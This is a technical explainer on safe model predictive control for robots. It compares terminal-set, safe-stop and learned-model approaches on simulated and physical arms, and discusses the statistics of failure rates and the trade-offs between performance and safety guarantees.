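Experimenters cannot exactly reproduce the starting conditions of a run on a physical robot. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), the evaluators matched ten starting arrangements by overlaying camera images. They ran each of two controllers twice from every arrangement without knowing which one was running, so they could not set up the scene more carefully for the method they favoured.

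### Six controllers on one robot arm

The 2026 study by Lunardi and colleagues follows much of this protocol. They simulated Unitree's six-joint Z1 arm with four joints moving. The tip had to reach a target close to a ball and the ground. Each controller made 400 runs from the same random joint positions, starting at rest. A run lasted 4 seconds (800 steps of 5 milliseconds) and failed if a joint hit its limit or the tip hit an obstacle.

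The simulated arm matched the controllers' model exactly, so the terminal set was the only proxy. Lunardi and colleagues imposed no speed limit on the arm's tip, to test whether the terminal constraint could make an otherwise unsafe controller safe.

The table lists the six controllers. The last column gives the time within which 99% of the planning steps finished.

| Controller | Requirement on the plan | Fallback | Computing time |
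|---|---|---|---|
| No terminal constraint | None | None | 4.68 ms |
| Zero velocity | Ends at rest | None | 4.18 ms |
| Soft terminal constraint | Ends in the learned set, or pays a penalty | None | 7.76 ms |
| Hard terminal constraint | Ends in the learned set | Old plan, then safe stop | 4.15 ms |
| Receding constraint | Is in the learned set at a step that moves along the plan | Old plan, then safe stop | 4.78 ms |
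| Parallel constraint | Is in the learned set at one of its steps | Old plan, then safe stop | Not measured |

Planning was fastest with the hard terminal constraint, so the learned set did not slow planning in general. Only the soft constraint exceeded the 5-millisecond step, so it could not have run reliably at this rate. Lunardi and colleagues solved the parallel scheme's problems one after another, but they expect each to take about as long as a hard-constraint problem if run in parallel.

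The stopping path was also calculated fast enough. The 423 calculations took 1.7 milliseconds on average, and all but one finished within 5 milliseconds.

With a horizon of 15 steps, the controller without a terminal constraint failed in almost 70% of its runs. The zero-velocity controller never failed at any horizon. The failure rates of the four controllers with the learned set depended less on the horizon than the unconstrained controller's did. At horizons of up to 30 steps, the three with a safe stop failed less often than the one with a soft constraint.

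At a horizon of 45 steps, Lunardi and colleagues varied the safety margin on the learned set. Larger margins led to fewer failures for the controllers with a safe stop. The receding and parallel schemes were the safest, and the receding scheme failed in less than 2% of runs once the margin exceeded 30%.

In the same test, the cost surplus of the controllers with the learned set rose only from about 15% to about 18% as the margin grew. The zero-velocity controller's surplus was always above 30% and rose steeply at shorter horizons. With a learned set, the arm therefore lost roughly half as much performance as when every plan had to end at rest, but it still failed occasionally.

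Most of the increase from 15% to 18% came from safe stops. A larger margin triggers more of them, and the arm often stops far from the target before it starts again. The cost at each step is 500 times the squared distance to the target in metres, plus a small penalty for acceleration. Waiting half a metre away therefore adds 125 to the total cost at each step, compared with 5 at a distance of 10 centimetres.

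When Lunardi and colleagues varied the horizon, the three schemes with a safe stop had a slightly lower surplus than the controller without a terminal constraint. The latter often overshot the target and had to come back. It minimises the cost of each plan, which differs from the closed-loop cost when the horizon is this short. The terminal constraint happened to correct part of this error by limiting the speed at the end of the plan.

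### Which runs the surplus leaves out

Lunardi and colleagues excluded a start from the cost surplus if any controller failed from it. This avoids comparing the cost of a crash with that of a completed task, but it also removes the most informative starts. With 15-step plans, the unconstrained controller failed in almost 70% of its runs, so the surplus can cover little more than 120 of the 400 starts, all of them starts where the arm avoided failure without a terminal constraint.

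The excluded starts also change with the horizon, so two points on the curve of surplus against horizon may describe different tasks. To avoid this, a tester could compare each pair of controllers on all the starts that both completed and report how many there were.

The study also did not measure how many moving states each terminal set excludes. Before the comparison, Lunardi and colleagues selected starts for which an optimiser could find an initial plan. All the runs also began at rest, where the arm can satisfy the zero-velocity constraint by holding still. For the cart 30 metres from the wall, a test that always starts at rest would not distinguish a top starting speed of 2 metres per second from one of 7.7.

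The full-length optimum is only the best solution the optimiser found by starting from the best controller run and improving it locally. If a better route exists elsewhere, every controller's true surplus is higher than the reported one.

### How much the safe stop contributes

In the 2026 comparison, the three proposed schemes had a safe stop and reused the previous plan when a new one violated joint limits or hit an obstacle. The three baselines had neither safeguard. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the learned set from that of the safeguards.

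The 2024 conference paper by Lunardi and colleagues added the safe stop to the soft constraint and changed nothing else. The test used a simulated three-joint arm whose target lay close to a joint limit. Each controller made 100 runs with a safety margin of 2% and 100 with a margin of 10%, all from the same starts and with a horizon of 35 steps. The number of completed tasks was the same with both margins.

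| Controller | Completed | Stopped safely, 2% margin | Failed, 2% margin | Stopped safely, 10% margin | Failed, 10% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No terminal constraint | 69 | – | 31 | – | 31 |
| Soft terminal constraint | 69 | – | 31 | – | 31 |
| Soft constraint with safe stop | 70 | 11 | 19 | 22 | 8 |
| Hard constraint with safe stop | 70 | 8 | 22 | 21 | 9 |
| Receding constraint with safe stop | 77 | 18 | 5 | 20 | 3 |

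The soft constraint alone did not reduce the number of failures. With the larger margin, adding the safe stop reduced failures from 31 to 8, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Almost all of the avoided failures became safe stops, and the number of completed tasks rose by only one.

The receding constraint reduced the failures further, from 8 to 3, but this difference is less certain. If the receding scheme's three failures occurred at starts where the other controller also failed, the outcomes differ at five starts, all in favour of the receding scheme. Two equally reliable controllers would produce a result this one-sided about 6% of the time. If the two controllers failed at entirely different starts, the split is 8 to 3, and equally reliable controllers would produce one at least this uneven about 23% of the time. The published totals do not show which case applies, so studies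 that use paired tests should report the outcome at each start.

The receding scheme also had an advantage in this simulation, because Lunardi and colleagues assumed its stopping path would be ready in time, although the computation was still too slow.

A safe stop works only if the learned set leaves enough room for it. Fontanari and colleagues tested the parallel scheme on the same kind of arm with 500 starts. When they raised the margin from 2% to 15%, the share of attempted stops that failed fell from 91% to 37%, and the scheme's overall failure rate fell from 13.4% to 1.8%.

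The margin may not explain all of that improvement. Fontanari and colleagues drew new starts for each margin and kept only those from which every controller could solve its first planning problem. A larger margin makes this problem harder, so the selection may have removed some difficult starts.

Their comparisons at a single margin do use identical starts. With a 15% margin, the parallel scheme completed 11.6 percentage points more tasks than the receding scheme and failed 0.6 points fewer. With a 2% margin, it completed 4 points more but also failed 1.8 points more. On the tasks both schemes completed with the 2% margin, the parallel scheme averaged 225 steps and the receding scheme 262.

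Some results did not follow the expected pattern. For example, one version of the parallel scheme did better with 8 processor cores than with 16. Fontanari and colleagues suggest that such differences may be statistical outliers, since 500 runs are relatively few.

### From failures of invariance to failed runs

Lunardi and colleagues attribute their schemes' better results to the weaker conditions on the set. In their check of the four-joint set, the weakest condition failed at 0.02% of the states near the edge, compared with 0.91% for ordinary invariance.

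A failure rate below 1% can matter because the controller relies on the set at every step. Suppose 100 plans in a run end near the edge, and each independently has a 0.91% chance of ending in a state from which the arm cannot stay in the set. At least one such state would then occur in 60% of runs, compared with 2% of runs if the chance were 0.02%. Real plans are not independent because successive ones end in similar states, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly small failure rates can add up.

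However, this does not explain the receding scheme's low failure rate, because the scheme's own condition failed three quarters as often as ordinary invariance did. The safe stop is a more likely explanation.

### Perturbed dynamics and a physical arm

To test the effect of model errors, Lunardi and colleagues simulated the arm with five moving joints. It had to reach through a window-shaped obstacle without touching it. Before each run, they changed the links' inertial parameters, such as their masses, by random amounts up to a set percentage. The controllers still used the original model and planned 25 steps ahead, each 10 milliseconds long, with a 20% safety margin on the learned set.

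To leave room for these errors, Lunardi and colleagues widened the simulated arm's joint limits by 0.4% of their range at each end and shrank the obstacles by 1.5 millimetres. Tightening the controllers' limits instead would have required training a new network for each margin.

Across 100 runs at each level of error, failures became more frequent as the error grew. The unconstrained controller failed most often, the receding and parallel schemes failed much less often, and the zero-velocity controller failed least. The schemes with a safe stop had a cost surplus close to that of the unconstrained controller, while the zero-velocity controller had a high one.

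In a second test, the parameters varied by up to 10% and the size of the added margins changed. Larger margins reduced failures. With small margins, the receding and parallel schemes had about 10% fewer failures than the unconstrained controller and the controllers with an ordinary terminal constraint.

The surplus in these tests is measured against a different reference, the lowest-cost run by any controller at the same level of error. That run may have involved an arm with favourable parameters, so part of the surplus reflects differences between the simulated arms. The percentages are therefore not comparable with the 15% to 18% from the four-joint test.

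All the runs also began from the same position, so they test the controllers on different arms but not from different starting positions. Random changes in mass are a milder test than a learned model, whose errors can be concentrated where data are missing, as with the cart's hard braking.

*safe-control-gym* (2021), a benchmark for learning-based controllers, tested learned dynamics with a controller that used a Gaussian process to correct a deliberately wrong initial model. This controller needed far fewer training examples than a trial-and-error learner with an added safety layer to reduce its constraint violations, although both performed similarly after training. On a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a path wider than its limits allowed, it also violated its constraints less than a linear predictive controller that kept the wrong parameters. These tests compared whole controllers,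 so they do not isolate the effect of a terminal set.

On the physical Z1, Lunardi and colleagues tested only the receding scheme. All six joints moved, and the arm followed a box in a person's hand while keeping 15 centimetres away from it. The person deliberately guided the arm towards the obstacles, and the arm stayed within all its limits.

Each plan started from the state that the previous plan had predicted, not from the arm's measured state, because high joint friction would have interfered with feedback. The arm's built-in controller then followed the planned positions. Model error therefore could not disrupt the planning, but the planner would not have reacted if the real arm had fallen behind.

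In the experiment, the method planned for a six-joint arm at nearly the required speed. The optimiser finished in 8.3 milliseconds or less in 99% of cases, within the 10-millisecond step, but only 92% of cycles finished in time once the other calculations were included. Lunardi and colleagues expect a faster programming language to close most of this gap.

### What zero failures can show

The zero-velocity controller had no failures in 400 runs, but this does not prove that its failure rate is zero. If each run independently fails with probability p, all n runs succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So n runs without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not seen a particular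 complication in a series of more than 30 operations.

For 400 runs the limit is 0.75%. Repeating the same 400 starts with another horizon does not halve the limit, because the new runs are not independent of the old ones. If the model is exact, the proof of recursive feasibility is another reason to expect no failures from the zero-velocity controller.

Small tests on physical robots leave the failure rate much less certain. In the pedestrian test by Derajić and colleagues, the robot with the learned set succeeded in all ten trials. The exact formula, which is better than the rule for so few trials, gives an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate. After a single successful run, the limit would be 95%.

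A failure rate estimated from only a few failures is similarly uncertain. Seven failures in 400 runs is a rate of just under 2%, but the true rate could be as high as about 3.3%. To show that a controller fails less than once in 1,000 runs, a tester would need about 3,000 runs without a failure.

Two controllers can have different success rates even if their outcomes match in every test run. In *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams*, if outcomes were identical in all 3,000 shared scenarios, the new method could still succeed up to about 0.23 percentage points less often. This limit is larger than 3/n because it has to hold for 25 comparisons at once.

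All these limits apply only to runs like the ones in the test. For example, the cart with weak brakes could complete 3,000 trips that never require braking harder than 0.8, then hit the wall on the first trip that does.

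## Reducing the performance cost

On the simulated robot arm, plans that had to end in a learned set lost roughly half as much performance as plans that had to end at rest. An engineer can reduce the loss further with a longer horizon, a better terminal cost, a looser terminal constraint or a more accurate model. Most of these options take more computing time or weaken a guarantee.

### How a terminal cost limits the closed-loop cost

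The controller carries out only the first step of each plan, so a cheap plan does not guarantee a cheap run. It does if the terminal cost F never underestimates what comes after the plan. From every state x in the terminal set T, some allowed input u must lead to a state x⁺ in T with

ℓ(x, u) + F(x⁺) ≤ F(x).

Suppose also that the model is exact, the cost and constraints stay the same, and no cost is negative. Let V(x) be the cost of the best plan from x.

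1. After the first step, the controller can keep the rest of its plan and append the input u from the condition above. Dropping the first step saves its cost, ℓ(x, u(0)). Appending u adds nothing, because the cost of the extra step plus the new terminal cost is at most the old terminal cost.
2. The best new plan is at least as good as this one, so V falls by at least ℓ(x, u(0)).
3. The cost of each step is therefore at most the fall in V during that step. Over the whole run, these falls add up to at most V at the start.

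The closed-loop cost is therefore at most the cost of the first plan. The optimiser does not have to find the best plan every time, as long as it never returns a plan worse than the one in step 1.

Neither a longer horizon nor a larger terminal set can raise V. If the horizon grows by one step, the planner can extend its best plan to match without increasing its total cost. Enlarging the terminal set keeps every old plan available, but F must meet the condition throughout the larger set. Both changes can therefore lower the upper bound on the closed-loop cost. The closed-loop cost usually falls too, though this argument does not prove that it will.

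A water tank gives a simpler example than the cart. The state x is the distance of the water level from its target in centimetres. A pump changes the level by u, at most 1 centimetre per step, so x⁺ = x + u. Each step costs x² + u². Starting 1 centimetre from the target, the lowest possible total cost is 1.618. If every plan must end exactly at the target, the costs are as follows:

| Horizon | Cost of the first plan | Closed-loop cost | Excess over the optimum |
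|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2 | 2 | 23.6% |
| 2 steps | 1.667 | 1.625 | 0.4% |
| 3 steps | 1.625 | 1.618 | 0.01% |

A larger terminal set can replace a step of the horizon. A one-step plan that may end anywhere within 1 centimetre of the target, with terminal cost F = 2x², gives the same costs as a two-step plan with a fixed endpoint. Without any terminal cost or constraint, the lowest-cost one-step plan leaves the pump off. Its planned cost is 1, but the level never changes, so the total cost grows without bound.

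The limit also fails when the model is wrong. Suppose the tank leaks 0.1 centimetres per step and the model omits the leak. With two-step plans that end at the target, the level settles 0.15 centimetres too low, and every further step adds 0.0325 to the cost. In general, if model error raises V by up to e at each step, the closed-loop cost over K steps can exceed the cost of the first plan by up to K × e.

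### Lengthening the horizon

In the tank, the second planned step removes almost all of the excess cost, and the third removes little more. Most systems need more steps, but each extra step usually helps less than the one before. With a learned model, prediction errors build up along a longer plan unless feedback limits them.

A longer plan also takes longer to compute. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) tested a planner that needed 0.4 to 0.7 seconds for 10-step plans and 2.2 to 3.6 seconds for plans of 20 or 30 steps. The simulated robot violated its constraints less often with the longer plans. But each horizon had its own learned model, so differences between the models may explain part of the improvement.

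### Letting the planner choose where to stop

A fixed endpoint is restrictive because the system must be able to reach it within one plan. In the 30-metre example, the cart needs at least 11 steps to come to rest at the wall, so a controller whose plans must end there needs a horizon at least that long to start.

*On generalized terminal state constraints for model predictive control* (Fagiano and Teel, 2012) instead lets each plan end at any equilibrium, which the optimiser chooses together with the inputs. The paper proves that the problem stays feasible if the model is exact, because the next plan can follow the rest of the previous one and then stay at its endpoint for one more step. Every initial state that is feasible with the fixed endpoint remains feasible, and usually many others become feasible too. In the tank, where every level is an equilibrium, an N-step plan can reach a fixed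 target only from within N centimetres, but it can end at some equilibrium from any level.

This freedom removes the guarantee on cost. The equilibrium with the lowest cost to reach may be the one where the system already is, as in the tank with one-step plans and no terminal cost. Fagiano and Teel therefore add to the objective β times the cost of staying at the chosen equilibrium for one step. They also require that this cost never rise from one plan to the next.

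If the weight β is large enough, the planner chooses an equilibrium whose cost is within ε of the best one it can reach. The proof uses β = η/ε, where η is an upper bound on how much the cost of the rest of the plan can differ between two endpoints, so halving the tolerance ε doubles the weight. With this weight, if the best equilibrium is within reach of the starting state, the long-run average cost per step is at most ε above the cost of staying at that equilibrium. The proof assumes that the optimiser finds the global optimum, which is realistic for convex problems but rarely for a robot among obstacles.

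For starting states further away, Fagiano and Teel modify the algorithm. The controller accepts a new endpoint only if its cost is at least ε lower than the last endpoint's or already within ε of the best. Otherwise it continues with the old plan, which brings the system closer to the old endpoint. The method assumes that the system can reach a clearly better equilibrium from any that is not the best. A robot inside a U-shaped obstacle can violate this assumption, because every resting place it can reach within one plan may be further from the goal.

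In their examples, a much shorter horizon with a free endpoint performed about as well as a longer one with a fixed endpoint. This required one additional set of input variables for the optimiser.

### Dropping the terminal constraint

Without any terminal constraint or terminal cost, V leaves out everything after the last planned step, so it may fall by less than the cost of each step. A limit on closed-loop cost is still possible if V falls by at least a fixed fraction α of that cost:

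V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) − α ℓ(x, u).

Summing over the steps shows that α times the closed-loop cost is at most the initial value of V. Since V includes only the cost of the first N steps, its initial value is at most the optimal infinite-horizon cost. The closed-loop cost is therefore at most 1/α times that optimum. For α = 0.8, it exceeds the optimum by at most 25%.

In the tank with two-step plans, α is 0.9, so the closed-loop cost can be at most 11% above the optimum. The actual excess is 3%. With one-step plans the pump stays off, so α is zero and there is no limit on the excess.

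Pannek and Worthmann (2011), in *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints*, show that checking this inequality at every step can be too strict. For a linear system with two state variables and three-step plans, V rose after the first step from some starting states, although the runs converged quickly. V always fell over two steps. They therefore propose checking the inequality after several steps while the controller runs, which can allow a shorter horizon.

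The result also requires the set of allowed states to be control-invariant, meaning that from every state in the set, some allowed input keeps the system in the set. The cart's position limit alone does not guarantee this. The engineer would have to compute a control-invariant set and impose it at every step, which is at least as hard as finding a terminal set.

#### A weighted tail

Perez and colleagues avoid this requirement by proving their result only for certain starting states. Their plans have N + M steps, and the last M steps, the tail, count λ times as much as the others. The tail replaces the terminal cost. The plan does not have to end in a particular set, but the ordinary state and input limits apply throughout.

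Let V_M(x) be the cost of the best M-step plan without weights. The method assumes that in a set Ω near the target, where V_M is at most b, V_M falls at each step by at least α times the step's cost. If λ is at least 1/α, then λV_M falls by at least the step's full cost. The weighted tail therefore meets the condition for a terminal cost inside Ω, without the need to design a local controller.

It remains to ensure that the plan reaches Ω before the tail begins:

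1. Suppose the state at step N of the best plan lies outside Ω. Then the plan cannot have passed through Ω earlier. From a state in Ω, staying there would have been cheaper than leaving.
2. Outside Ω, each step costs at least some amount d. The first N steps therefore cost at least N × d, and the tail costs more than λb.
3. So if the best plan costs at most N × d + λb, the state at step N must lie in Ω.

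The states that meet the condition in step 3 form the certified region. Because V falls at every step, the system never leaves this region, and the problem stays feasible. Perez and colleagues prove that the closed-loop cost from any state in the region is at most λ times the optimum. With α = 0.8, the smallest permitted weight is λ = 1.25, so the cost is again at most 25% above the optimum.

A larger weight enlarges the certified region but loosens the limit. In the tank with N = 1 and M = 2, α is 0.9 and Ω extends 2 centimetres to either side of the target:

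| Weight λ | Certified distance from the target | Largest excess the theorem allows | Actual excess from 1 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | 2.47 cm | 11% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 2.91 cm | 900% | 17% |
| 100 | 2.99 cm | 9,900% | 23% |

A very large weight makes the tank's closed-loop cost almost as high as that of a one-step plan with a fixed endpoint, because reducing the tail then takes priority over all other costs. But the theorem's bound greatly overstates the loss, and the engineer can get a tighter one by solving the planning problem twice. The optimal planned cost with weight λ is an upper bound on the closed-loop cost, and with weight 1 it is a lower bound on the optimum. For λ = 10, these bounds are 1.94 and 1.6, so the closed-loop cost exceeds the optimum by at most 21%, compared with the theorem's 900%.

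The certified region cannot be larger than the set of states from which the system can reach Ω in N steps. In the tank, this set extends 3 centimetres from the target. A controller with Ω as a hard terminal constraint and the same N could start from any of these states, so the weighted tail saves design work but does not enlarge the guaranteed region. It also adds M planned steps. In their simulated example, Perez and colleagues used N = 10 and M = 6, with weights from 1.31 to 10,000.

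The theorem assumes an exact model. With a learned model, the real state after the first step may lie outside the certified region, and V may rise instead of falling.

#### Moving the target along

Another way to avoid a terminal constraint is to give the planner a temporary target. In *Transient performance of MPC for tracking without terminal constraints*, Ehmann, Köhler and Allgöwer (2025) let the optimiser choose an equilibrium as this target. The cost includes the distance from the planned states to the temporary target, and a penalty on the distance from the temporary target to the final one. The method caps the cost of the distance to the temporary target, summed over the plan.

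The cap has much of the same effect as a terminal constraint. If the total cost over N steps is at most η, at least one step has a cost of no more than η/N. With a long enough horizon, the plan must therefore pass close to its temporary target, and the method assumes that the system can reach the target from there at low cost.

Ehmann and colleagues derive a limit on the closed-loop cost over any time window. It consists of the best possible cost multiplied by 1/α, an error that shrinks as the window grows, and an amount that depends on how far the temporary targets are from the final one. In this result,

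α = 1 − (η/σ)(γ − 1)/N,

where σ describes how large the region near the target is, and γ how expensive it is to reach the target from there. If η/σ = 10 and γ = 2, the factor 1/α is 2 for a horizon of 20 steps and 1.11 for 100 steps. As the horizon and the window grow without limit, the closed-loop cost approaches the optimum. This requires a sufficiently high cap and a penalty on the temporary target that grows with the horizon.

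They simulated a chemical reactor to show what happens if the cap is too low. With a cap of 0.5, performance improved at first as the horizon grew but then worsened, because a long plan could stay under the cap only if its temporary target was close to the current state. With a cap of 10, longer horizons brought the reactor close to the optimal path. The low cap did keep the reactor stable with short horizons, whereas ordinary MPC without terminal constraints needed a horizon of at least 30 steps. They chose the caps and horizons by trial and error without checking the theorem's assumptions, so the simulation illustrates the trade-off but does not confirm the limit.

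### Learning a better model without leaving safety behind

Some of the performance cost comes from uncertainty about the model. If the cart's brakes could deliver anything between 0.7 and 1.1 metres per second squared, a safe controller must assume 0.7, which limits the cart to 3.35 metres per second at 8 metres from the wall. With the strongest brakes in this range, 4.20 would be safe. If new data narrow the range to between 0.78 and 0.82, the corresponding speeds are 3.53 and 3.62, so further learning can raise the safe speed by at most 2.5%.

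Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, make this comparison for whole plans. Their algorithm, SageDynX, uses Gaussian processes to maintain a set of plausible models, which contains the true model with high probability. It also needs a known safe set. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Find the highest reward that any plausible model would allow, and the highest reward that a plan can guarantee under all of them. If the two are close enough, stop exploring, return to the safe set and use the guaranteed plan.
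2. Otherwise, look for a plan that obeys the constraints and ends in the safe set under every plausible model. Under at least one of these models, the plan must also pass through a state where the predictions are still uncertain.
3. Follow the plan until it has produced an informative measurement.
4. Update the models and plan again from the current state.

Between plans, the system only needs to be able to return to the safe set, and the rest of its last plan ensures that it can. If the algorithm finds no informative plan from the current state, the system returns to the safe set and searches from there.

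The real system may never reach the uncertain state it is steered toward, because the model's prediction may be wrong, but the attempt provides useful data either way. If the system stays close to the predicted path, it measures the dynamics near the uncertain state. If it deviates further than small model errors and noise can explain, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the path, and the measurements there are informative.

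Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, the system always obeys its constraints and exploration ends in finite time. The number of planning rounds n satisfies

n/(βₙγₙ) ≤ 8H/(ε² log(1 + H/σ²)),

where H is the length of a plan, ε is the model error at which a measurement stops counting as informative, and σ describes the noise. βₙ reflects the width of the confidence intervals, and γₙ is the most information that the measurements from n rounds could contain. For common kernels, βₙγₙ grows more slowly than n, so the inequality must fail eventually. The limit on n is therefore finite, and exploration takes at most n × H time steps.

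The final plan's reward is within a constant times the chosen tolerance of the best reward that a safe plan could achieve. The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The engineer knows an upper bound on the norm of the unknown dynamics. SafeMPC, the earlier method based on Gaussian processes, requires a similar bound.
- The noise is bounded. The tolerance cannot be smaller than a certain multiple of this bound.
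- From every state in the safe set, a known controller keeps the system in the set under every plausible model, with some margin. The system can also move between any two states in the set within a fixed time.
- The model is already accurate inside the safe set.

The comparison includes only safe plans that the algorithm can discover by gradually changing plans it already knows to be safe. If every route to a better plan passes through unsafe plans, the algorithm may never find it. The reward also covers only one planning horizon. For the cart, a near-optimal two-second plan does not imply a near-optimal trip, because the result does not bound the total closed-loop cost.

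Learning can also take many measurements. For the squared-exponential kernel, they prove that the number of measurements any algorithm needs in the worst case grows at least in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is now the tolerance on the reward. Halving the tolerance therefore at least quadruples the number needed.

Two simulations tested SageDynX. In one, a drone with six state variables followed a heart-shaped path despite unknown aerodynamic effects, and in the other, a car with four state variables followed a race track. Both compared SageDynX with a controller that never learned and with one that explored for a fixed period (500 steps for the drone and 1,000 for the car) before pursuing the task. Performance was measured by regret, the accumulated distance from the path of a controller that knew the exact dynamics.

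Averaged over ten runs, SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of either alternative. Its regret rose at first while it gathered data, and then its path approached the optimal one. Computing a plan for the car took about 32 milliseconds. The advantage over the two-stage controller depends partly on how long that controller explored, so a shorter exploration period might have reduced the gap. The advantage over the controller that never learned is more direct evidence that online learning helped.

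### Learning the terminal cost

A terminal cost can also come from experience. If a known controller satisfies the constraints and F(x) is exactly the cost it would incur from x onward, then F meets the terminal cost condition with equality. The planner can then improve on that controller while using F to estimate the cost beyond the planning horizon. Rosolia and Borrelli's method uses a stored cost-to-go in this way for repeated tasks.

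Li and Lee (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning-Augmented Model Predictive Control*, learn the terminal cost from simulated runs with random disturbances. A Gaussian process estimates the average future cost μ and the uncertainty σ of this estimate. The terminal cost is

μ + κσ.

With a positive κ, the planner avoids states whose future cost is poorly known. The learning target is the average cost over many possible disturbances, so the planner does not have to simulate them. After each round of runs, the method updates the cost estimate and uses it in the next controller.

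The method was tested on a simulated chemical reactor, where the controller had to keep a product's concentration at a changing target. With κ = 3, the learned terminal cost reduced the squared tracking error by an average of 80.5% compared with a controller that had the same model, horizon and constraints but no terminal cost. The reduction ranged from 77% to 86% across five sets of random disturbances.

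With κ = 0 or κ = −3, the error sometimes rose between rounds. The runs with κ = 3 improved steadily, partly because, in these runs only, the method rejected any new controller that performed worse than the best one so far. One run with κ = 0 reached a lower error than the corresponding run with κ = 3, but only after several setbacks.

The comparison shows how much a short-horizon controller can gain from a terminal cost. It provides little evidence about safety, because it did not test the learned cost against a terminal set and the reactor stayed well within its limits. Li and Lee point out that the learned cost does not enforce a terminal set. A plan can still end in a state with no safe continuation if the learned cost is too low there.

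The uncertainty σ also does not measure the difference between the simulator and the real plant. If every simulated run contains the same modelling error, more runs reduce σ without correcting the error. For example, a terminal cost learned in a simulator where the cart's brakes are stronger than in reality would underestimate the cost of approaching the wall too fast, even with a small σ.

### Constraining every step in a learned world model

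Instead of a terminal set, Younger constrains how quickly the robot may approach danger at every planned step. The planner uses a world model: as in LS3, neural networks compress each observation into a list of numbers and predict how these numbers change. Another network estimates the distance to the nearest violation. Subtracting a safety margin from this estimate gives the barrier value h, and each planned step must satisfy

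h(next state) ≥ 0.95 × h(current state).

The robot may therefore use up at most 5% of its remaining distance per step. Starting from 1 metre, it could get no closer than 0.60 metres within ten steps.

In the model, this constraint keeps the whole plan away from obstacles, but it doesn't guarantee recursive feasibility because the barrier value measures distance, not the space the robot needs to stop or turn. A fast robot can satisfy the constraint throughout one plan and then have no input that satisfies it in the next.

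The planner starts from a plan found by random sampling and improves it by repeatedly solving a simplified version of the problem. If the result obeys every constraint in the model and no small change would improve it, the planner marks it as certified. If the planner converges to a plan that still violates a constraint, there is probably no feasible plan nearby. Sampling alone cannot show this, because it may have missed the feasible plans.

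In the tests, a simulated robot moved towards a series of goals among hazards. The world models were trained only on recorded runs, and an episode ended at the first violation. In the main comparison, across two tasks and several margins, 21% of the new planner's 240 episodes ended in a violation. Two planners that used only sampling, with the same computing time, each had a rate of 25%, but the differences are within statistical uncertainty. Without the sampled starting plan, the new planner's rate was 58%.

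The safety margin had a larger effect than the choice of planner. In the easier task, raising the margin from zero to 0.5 metres reduced the violation rate from 57% to 7%. The average reward peaked at 1.9 with a margin of 0.1 metres and fell to 0.6 at 0.5 metres. In the harder task, which had more obstacles, the violation rate fell from 37% to 13% at margins of 0.1 and 0.2 metres, but rose to 43% at 0.5 metres. With the largest margin, the planner converged to a plan that violated a constraint in 26% of steps, so there was often no room for a feasible plan.

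#### Certified in the model, unsafe in the world

With no margin in the easier task, the planner certified 97% of its plans, yet 57% of the episodes ended in a violation. The certificate applies only to the learned networks, so a certified plan can still lead to a violation if the compressed observation omits something important, the predicted motion is wrong, or the estimated distance is too large.

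Optimisation makes such errors more harmful. A planner that searches for high rewards tends to find plans whose rewards the model overestimates, and recorded data cannot correct predictions for actions that nobody took, such as hard braking in the cart example.

To transfer a certificate to the real system, the engineer needs error bounds that hold for the planned states and inputs. If the estimated distance to an obstacle is wrong by at most 0.1 metres and the predicted position by at most 0.15 metres, a planned distance of 0.25 metres rules out a collision at that step. A fixed margin of 0.25 metres does so only if both bounds are correct, and for most neural networks no one can prove such bounds outside the training data.

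The barrier was still useful as a warning. With margins of at least 0.1 metres, a violation occurred within the planning horizon after about 0.04% of plans that met the barrier constraint and 3% of plans that did not. Between 93% and 98% of violations followed a plan that the model had flagged as unsafe. Younger had no fallback for these cases and suggests adding one. A safe stop like the one used by Lunardi and colleagues might prevent some of these violations if the robot still has room to stop when the warning comes.

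### Matching options to situations

| Situation | Option | What it improves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is accurate and the computer has time to spare | A longer horizon | Lower limit on closed-loop cost, more feasible starts | Computing time, and larger prediction errors if the model is learned |
| The system can rest safely in many places | Plans that may end at any equilibrium | More feasible starts with a short horizon | No cost guarantee unless the terminal weight is large enough |
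| The model is accurate but a terminal set is hard to design | A weighted tail | No terminal set or local controller to design | More planned steps, and a guarantee only in the certified region |
| The target changes often or is far away | A temporary target with a cap on the tracking cost | Stability with shorter horizons | A cap that is too low makes performance worse |
| The same task repeats from the same start | Stored states and costs from past runs | Lower cost from run to run | Routes far from past runs remain undiscovered |
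| The model is uncertain but a safe set is known | Online learning with a guaranteed way back | Near-optimal plans and safety during learning | Requires valid error bounds, and covers performance over one horizon only |
| A good simulator exists and the constraints are far away | A learned terminal cost | Much lower cost with a short horizon | No guarantee that plans end in a safe state |
| Only recorded data exist and some failures are acceptable | A learned barrier at every step | A useful warning of unsafe plans | Safety only in the model, and lower rewards with large margins |
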